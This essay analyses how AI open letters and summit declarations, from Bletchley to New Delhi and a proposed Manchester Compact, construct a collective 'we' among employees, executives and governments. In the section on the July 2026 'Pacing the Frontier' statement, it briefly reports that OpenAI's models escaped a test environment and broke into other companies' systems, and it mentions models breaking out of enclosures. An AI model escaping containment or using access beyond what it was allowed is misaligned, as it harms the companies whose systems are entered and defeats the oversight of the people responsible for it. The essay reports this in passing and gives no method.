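Employees have a "we" with clear limits, because a person either works at Google or doesn't. In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. "We Will Not Be Divided" was an open letter for staff of those two companies to sign. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, it urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing the same two uses.

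The letter, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), argues that the Pentagon's strategy works only if "none of us know where the others stand", and that the letter therefore "serves to create shared understanding and solidarity". Charland thought a text had to present its people as already existing. The letter's title does this, since only a united group can refuse to be divided, but the body openly describes solidarity as something still to be created.

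The joint letter gathered signatures quickly. An early report by The Decoder listed nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* listed 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google as of 28 February, and by 10 March Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900. OpenAI's 93 may be more impressive than Google's 573, since Google is by far the larger company.

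The letter's organisers worked at neither Google nor OpenAI, but they wrote "us" on behalf of people at both. The two firms were competitors and their people had no common organisation, yet hundreds of them accepted the description. The letter therefore can't simply have been a statement of an existing group's views, which makes it a strong case for Charland's theory. In some ways it is a better case than Quebec, where Québécois themselves wrote the White Paper.

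The grievance, however, already existed. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same red lines. Google staff had also protested in 2018 against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. People like this didn't need a letter to give them a shared identity. They may only have needed information that others would hold out too, which requires no fellow feeling.

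Later events give some support to each view. When Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached court, employees of rival companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Fortune called this an unusual show of solidarity, though the employees said they were acting in a personal capacity. Backing a competitor in court is much more awkward than signing an online statement, which suggests that some of them felt part of something larger than their employer.

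But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and some of its researchers publicly criticised the deal. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, more than 560 Google employees later asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work. This demand went further than the earlier one, but the "we" again included only one company's employees.

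### Executives and employees in one "we"

In "We Will Not Be Divided", "we" meant the employees, as distinct from "our leaders". *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, used the first person plural for both groups. The statement warns that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It says that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

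The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously. The signers included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signers by 2 August.

The signers are numerous for such a small industry, but they are still a minority of it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces a count in which signers make up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Senior people were much more likely to sign. Those who did include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

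The public comments show the same spread of opinion as the interviews with signers of the pause letter. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted preparations that might include an indefinite ban.

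The statement's wording allowed people with different views to sign it. Nate Soares complained that readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean fixing models that sometimes break out of their enclosures, while signers could mean preventing machines from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice, because a plainer text would have lost signatures. The statement seems to imply at least two readers, whereas Black's second persona is a single implied reader.

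The most ambitious "we" is in a comment by Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google. He thought coordination would become possible once "all of us in China & the US and at the various labs" saw that everyone else wanted to slow down too. Such a group would be a new kind of people, made up of competitors on both sides of a geopolitical rivalry. Nearly all the signatures so far came from four American companies, so they show very little of this group.

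OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which is odd because it is a petition about the pace of AI and these companies set that pace. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". In its endorsement, OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

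It is unclear whether a public that includes the executives can put pressure on them. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog argued that employee letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, and doubted that this letter would influence the government. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they give officials cover to act.

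There is a decent argument for including everyone, even executives, in the same "we". If a company that slows down alone just loses ground to less careful rivals, then its executives are constrained too. Confronting one's own boss then achieves little, and it makes sense to ask for rules that bind every company.

AI companies can evidently do some things alone when they are frightened enough. Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The only opponent in the statement is competitive pressure, so an employee can warn about the race without accusing the people who run it. Swante Scholz of Google was blunter, writing, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". A petition that asked the companies for something specific, such as a limit on how much AI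 research they automate, would be a better test of this public, and fewer executives would probably sign it.

In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) directly asked the leading labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outside verification, because AI was likely to move faster than government. About five weeks earlier, the labs' employees had asked government to act because the labs couldn't.

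At least one signer of the July statement, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned from Anthropic by early September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Giving up a job at Anthropic just before the company went public is much stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, but it doesn't show that the statement produced the conviction. By resigning, Coxon also left the group on whose behalf the statement was made.

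Open letters about AI have become common enough to attract a parody, "Open Letter on Open Letters", which rejects the form altogether. The parody is a small problem for Charland's account of interpellation, because anyone who enjoys it knows exactly how these letters address their readers and still declines to join.

### Agreeing about Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that "we must reject" its attempt to amass power.

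The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had "joined a rare coalition", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the statement. The word "joined" suggests that the coalition already existed, which is Charland's "trick".

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon and three founders or heads of PauseAI groups, which campaign to stop the development of more powerful AI systems. The philosopher Émile Torres signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". TESCREAL is an acronym for a bundle of ideologies that Torres considers dangerous and sees in much of the AI safety movement. The novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed. Several signers run their own AI companies, so they may have commercial as well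 as public-spirited motives.

Careful wording helped here too. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an open-source developer can read as too much regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the center's announcement accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Both accusations could be true, but they would appeal to rather different people.

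Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This argument is much weaker if the race to build powerful AI could be stopped, so Barkett's criticism of essays that make AGI seem inevitable applies to it. The PauseAI founders think the race could be stopped. An accelerationist doesn't want it stopped, and can object only to who is winning or to how much power the winner would get.

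Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told reporters that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The statement gives them no common name or history, and it lists the signers under the titles they already had. Its only call to action is to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, and it doesn't specify how. The share sale the next day raised more than $81 billion, a record. If Anthropic closed, the PauseAI founders would presumably oppose OpenAI next, while Verdon would presumably want somebody else to build the technology faster.

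## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, but only governments and international organisations can join a summit declaration.

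### "For the good of all"

"We" has a more consistent meaning in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) than in any of the open letters. It always means the governments, which affirm, welcome, recognise, encourage and resolve. The beneficiary is "all", as in "for the good of all", and the word "humanity" doesn't appear.

The governments say that nations, international bodies, companies, civil society and academia will need to work together on safety. Ordinary people aren't among them, though they appear earlier as a public whose "trust and confidence in AI systems" the governments want to foster.

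The danger that unites the signatories comes from "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. They worry about misuse and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warn of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This wording stops short of the Center for AI Safety's statement five months earlier, which spoke of extinction. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI safety, a commentary called *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the wording "maybe B+" and gave more credit for the number and importance of the countries that signed. That judgment seems right, since the signatories included both China and the United States.

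The governments commit to fairly little. On frontier risks, they resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. They also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier safety. They set no deadlines, but look forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration's story thus continues at another summit, whereas Quebec's White Paper left voters to finish its story.

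### Codebreakers as ancestors

The British hosts supplied the history that the declaration lacks. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) reminded delegates that Alan Turing and others had cracked the Enigma cipher at Bletchley, "where we used the world's first electronic computer". Sunak was born in 1980, so his "we" refers to the British across generations. He hoped the summit would add a chapter "worthy of its place in the story of Bletchley Park".

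Technology secretary Michelle Donelan offered everyone in the room the same ancestors in her opening speech, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. She quoted Turing's remark that "we can only see a short distance ahead" and replied that today "we can indeed see a little further". To introduce the more disputed risks, she cited another Bletchley codebreaker, the mathematician I.J. Good, on taking science fiction seriously. Good is arguably the better ancestor for an AI safety summit, because he described in 1965 how machines might design ever better machines.

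The White Paper tied its readers to the settlers of New France by descent. The delegates from 28 countries at Bletchley Park could be linked only by the building where they met and the problem they faced. The building's history made it an awkward link, because the codebreakers had worked, in Donelan's words, "in service of their country and their values" against Germany, Italy and Japan, all of which signed the declaration. Donelan moved on quickly to a challenge that "transcends national boundaries".

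Bletchley works much better as a past for Britain than for a group of nations. When the UK government announced the venue, it linked the choice to the country's "proud tradition of being at the frontier of new technology advancements". For the group, Donelan had a more suitable precedent in the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed within two years of the ozone hole's discovery. The YouTube creators of Team Human used the same success three years later.

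If the speeches hailed anyone, they hailed the delegates. Donelan called them "the architects of this AI era" and said that "we in this room" were responsible for ensuring that the risks never materialise. Everyone else would get what Sunak called "the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". Readers of the pause letter had at least been asked to worry and add their names.

### Who was in the room

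In *AI policymaking as drama* (2024), the technology policy scholars Alison Powell and Fenwick McKelvey treat meetings like this one as theatre, with stages, roles and changes of scene. They draw on Kenneth Burke, whose idea of identification Charland also used, for the principle that a setting limits which actors and actions seem to belong in it. They argue that the scene in Britain in the mid-2010s was AI ethics, with companies and governments issuing statements of principle, and that by late 2023 it was safety, which brought in new experts and sidelined others.

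Powell and McKelvey note that the Bletchley summit was invitation-only. Many company representatives attended, along with a handful of senior politicians and some academics, but very few of Britain's civil society groups. A research consultancy organised a parallel series of events, the AI Fringe, where people discussed work, access rights and public accountability.

Powell and McKelvey rely largely on their own experience, and they admit that nobody invited them to Bletchley. One of them had worked on a project about racial justice and the environmental costs of AI that struggled to find a place in the policy debate, so they are not neutral about how that debate has changed. Their best evidence comes from Canada. The minister introducing an AI bill told a parliamentary committee that the government had held more than 300 meetings or consultations about it. A list later showed that most were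 with industry and took place after the bill's release. One of the two was on the list for what they had thought was a friendly meeting.

The risks can still be real when a summit is staged, and every summit chooses whom to invite. But that choice matters more when the hosts tell their guests that they are the architects of an era.

The performance's effects are less clear. Powell and McKelvey suspect the declaration had a negligible effect on Britain's regulatory framework. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the UK shifted its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity's public interest. Both could be right, because a government can start testing models and hosting summits without passing new rules for companies.

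### From Safety to Action

The word "safety" soon disappeared from the summits' names. South Korea called its meeting in May 2024 the AI Seoul Summit, France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

The Paris declaration was "on inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet". Its signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid concentrated markets and make AI trustworthy. They gave more attention to AI's effects on jobs and energy use than to catastrophe. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories. The Law Gazette counts 60 national governments, including China's, plus the EU and the African Union.

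The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The US gave no formal reasons, but according to CSIS it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that his government wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". Britain's complaint was almost the opposite, with a government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* saying the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint exactly what the government disagreed with.

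*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, offers a kinder reading, in which Britain's refusal to sign showed some willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. That was plausible at the time, but a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is vague about governance and doesn't mention national security. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit a wish to stay close to Washington at least as well as they fit a defence of Bletchley.

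### "We, the participants"

*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the New Delhi declaration in full. The declaration opens with the Sanskrit principle "Sarvajan hitaya, sarvajan sukhaya" ("Welfare for all, Happiness of all"). The signatories hold that AI will fulfil its promise only if all of humanity shares in the benefits. They then introduce themselves: "We, the participants from countries and international organisations, gathered in New Delhi". A later Sanskrit phrase means "the world is one family".

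The number of countries included in the declaration's "we" was still unsettled nine days before the summit. A draft from that date in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) has "(number) countries" in its opening and lists the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". These placeholders illustrate Derrida's puzzle about signers who speak for a people that doesn't exist yet.

By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had joined the New Delhi Declaration. The Indian IT minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91. Reports of "88 countries" or "91 countries" are slightly wrong because both totals include the two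 organisations.

The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. One of its sentences seems to be a weaker version of one from the 2023 Bletchley declaration. At Bletchley, the governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of potential risks was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

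The focus has accordingly shifted from people whom AI might harm to people who are owed a share of it. The Bletchley Declaration also mentioned the digital divide and help for developing countries, so this is a change of emphasis, though a large one. The change is reasonable, since the New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, and a country with few data centres may well care more about access to AI than about losing control of models it doesn't have.

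In Charland's terms, people who are owed a share could be a more promising collective than people at risk, because they have a grievance and a plausible opponent. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. At the summit, Yoshua Bengio warned of a world with "two hegemons", and some attendees hoped for a coalition of middle powers. But both countries endorsed the declaration, so they could hardly be named in it as the problem. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people discussed loss of control and other risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of this reached the official outcome.

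India did ask its citizens to take a pledge, though not through the declaration. According to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, 250,946 people took the "Responsible AI Pledge" within 24 hours, which set a Guinness World Record. Far fewer people signed the superintelligence statement. But the campaign was aimed partly at students, and a record attempt gives people a reason to click that has little to do with AI. The pledge also gives people a role similar to that of the responsible user, which AI companies offer in their documents.

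### Diplomatic compromises

A diplomat might find most of this irrelevant. On this view, delegations negotiate the text as they would a trade agreement, until everyone can accept it, and nobody drafts a declaration to tell Kenyans or Koreans who they are.

The objection is mostly right about the texts, and *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) supports it. The study covers 47 documents on AI governance, most of them non-binding, and finds that drafters much prefer nouns such as "protection" to verbs such as "protect". The noun makes protection look like something already agreed, so readers are less likely to ask who will do the protecting. Qiu and Cheng argue that this helps create surface consensus but makes the rules harder to enforce. The technique resembles Charland's "trick", except that the text presupposes an agreement instead of a people.

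Declarations could still help shape a public later by founding institutions and supplying a vocabulary. Quebec's government, after all, had schools and language laws as well as a White Paper. Bletchley does seem to have helped found institutions, but the credit probably belongs to the summit rather than the declaration, because the summit gave leaders a date by which they needed something to announce. Around that time Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test new models, and countries agreed to nominate experts for a scientific report that Bengio would chair, on the model of the UN's climate panel. The declaration itself establishes no institute and promises only to support a research network.

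The vocabulary has lasted less well. Qiu and Cheng find that safety is the most prominent principle in their documents and suggest that it may be "incipient law", an expectation that could later become binding. Their count should be read with care because it combines nine words, including "protection", which in these texts often refers to personal data. The documents also run only to 2024. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change from "safety" to "security" is substantive, because in Qiu and Cheng's documents "safety" usually concerns accidents and faults within a system, while "security" concerns attacks from outside and most often appears beside the word "national".

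### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made loss of control a central concern again. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the single principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there.

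Burnham's warning drew on conversations with the AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, and with the heads of AI labs. He asked the institute to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

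Burnham proposes four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. These guardrails are more specific than anything in the New Delhi text, though they are only proposals. The public would get information and reassurance, but citizens would again have nothing to join.

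The announcement does not mention codebreakers. The name probably comes from Burnham's time as mayor of Greater Manchester, though Turing was also working in Manchester when he asked whether machines could think. Burnham's "humans" are defined by contrast with AI, so defining them takes less history than defining the Québécois did. The principle does not specify which humans keep control, so control by a handful of executives would satisfy it. Burnham himself says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. That phrase is unlikely to remain after the negotiations, because the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia.
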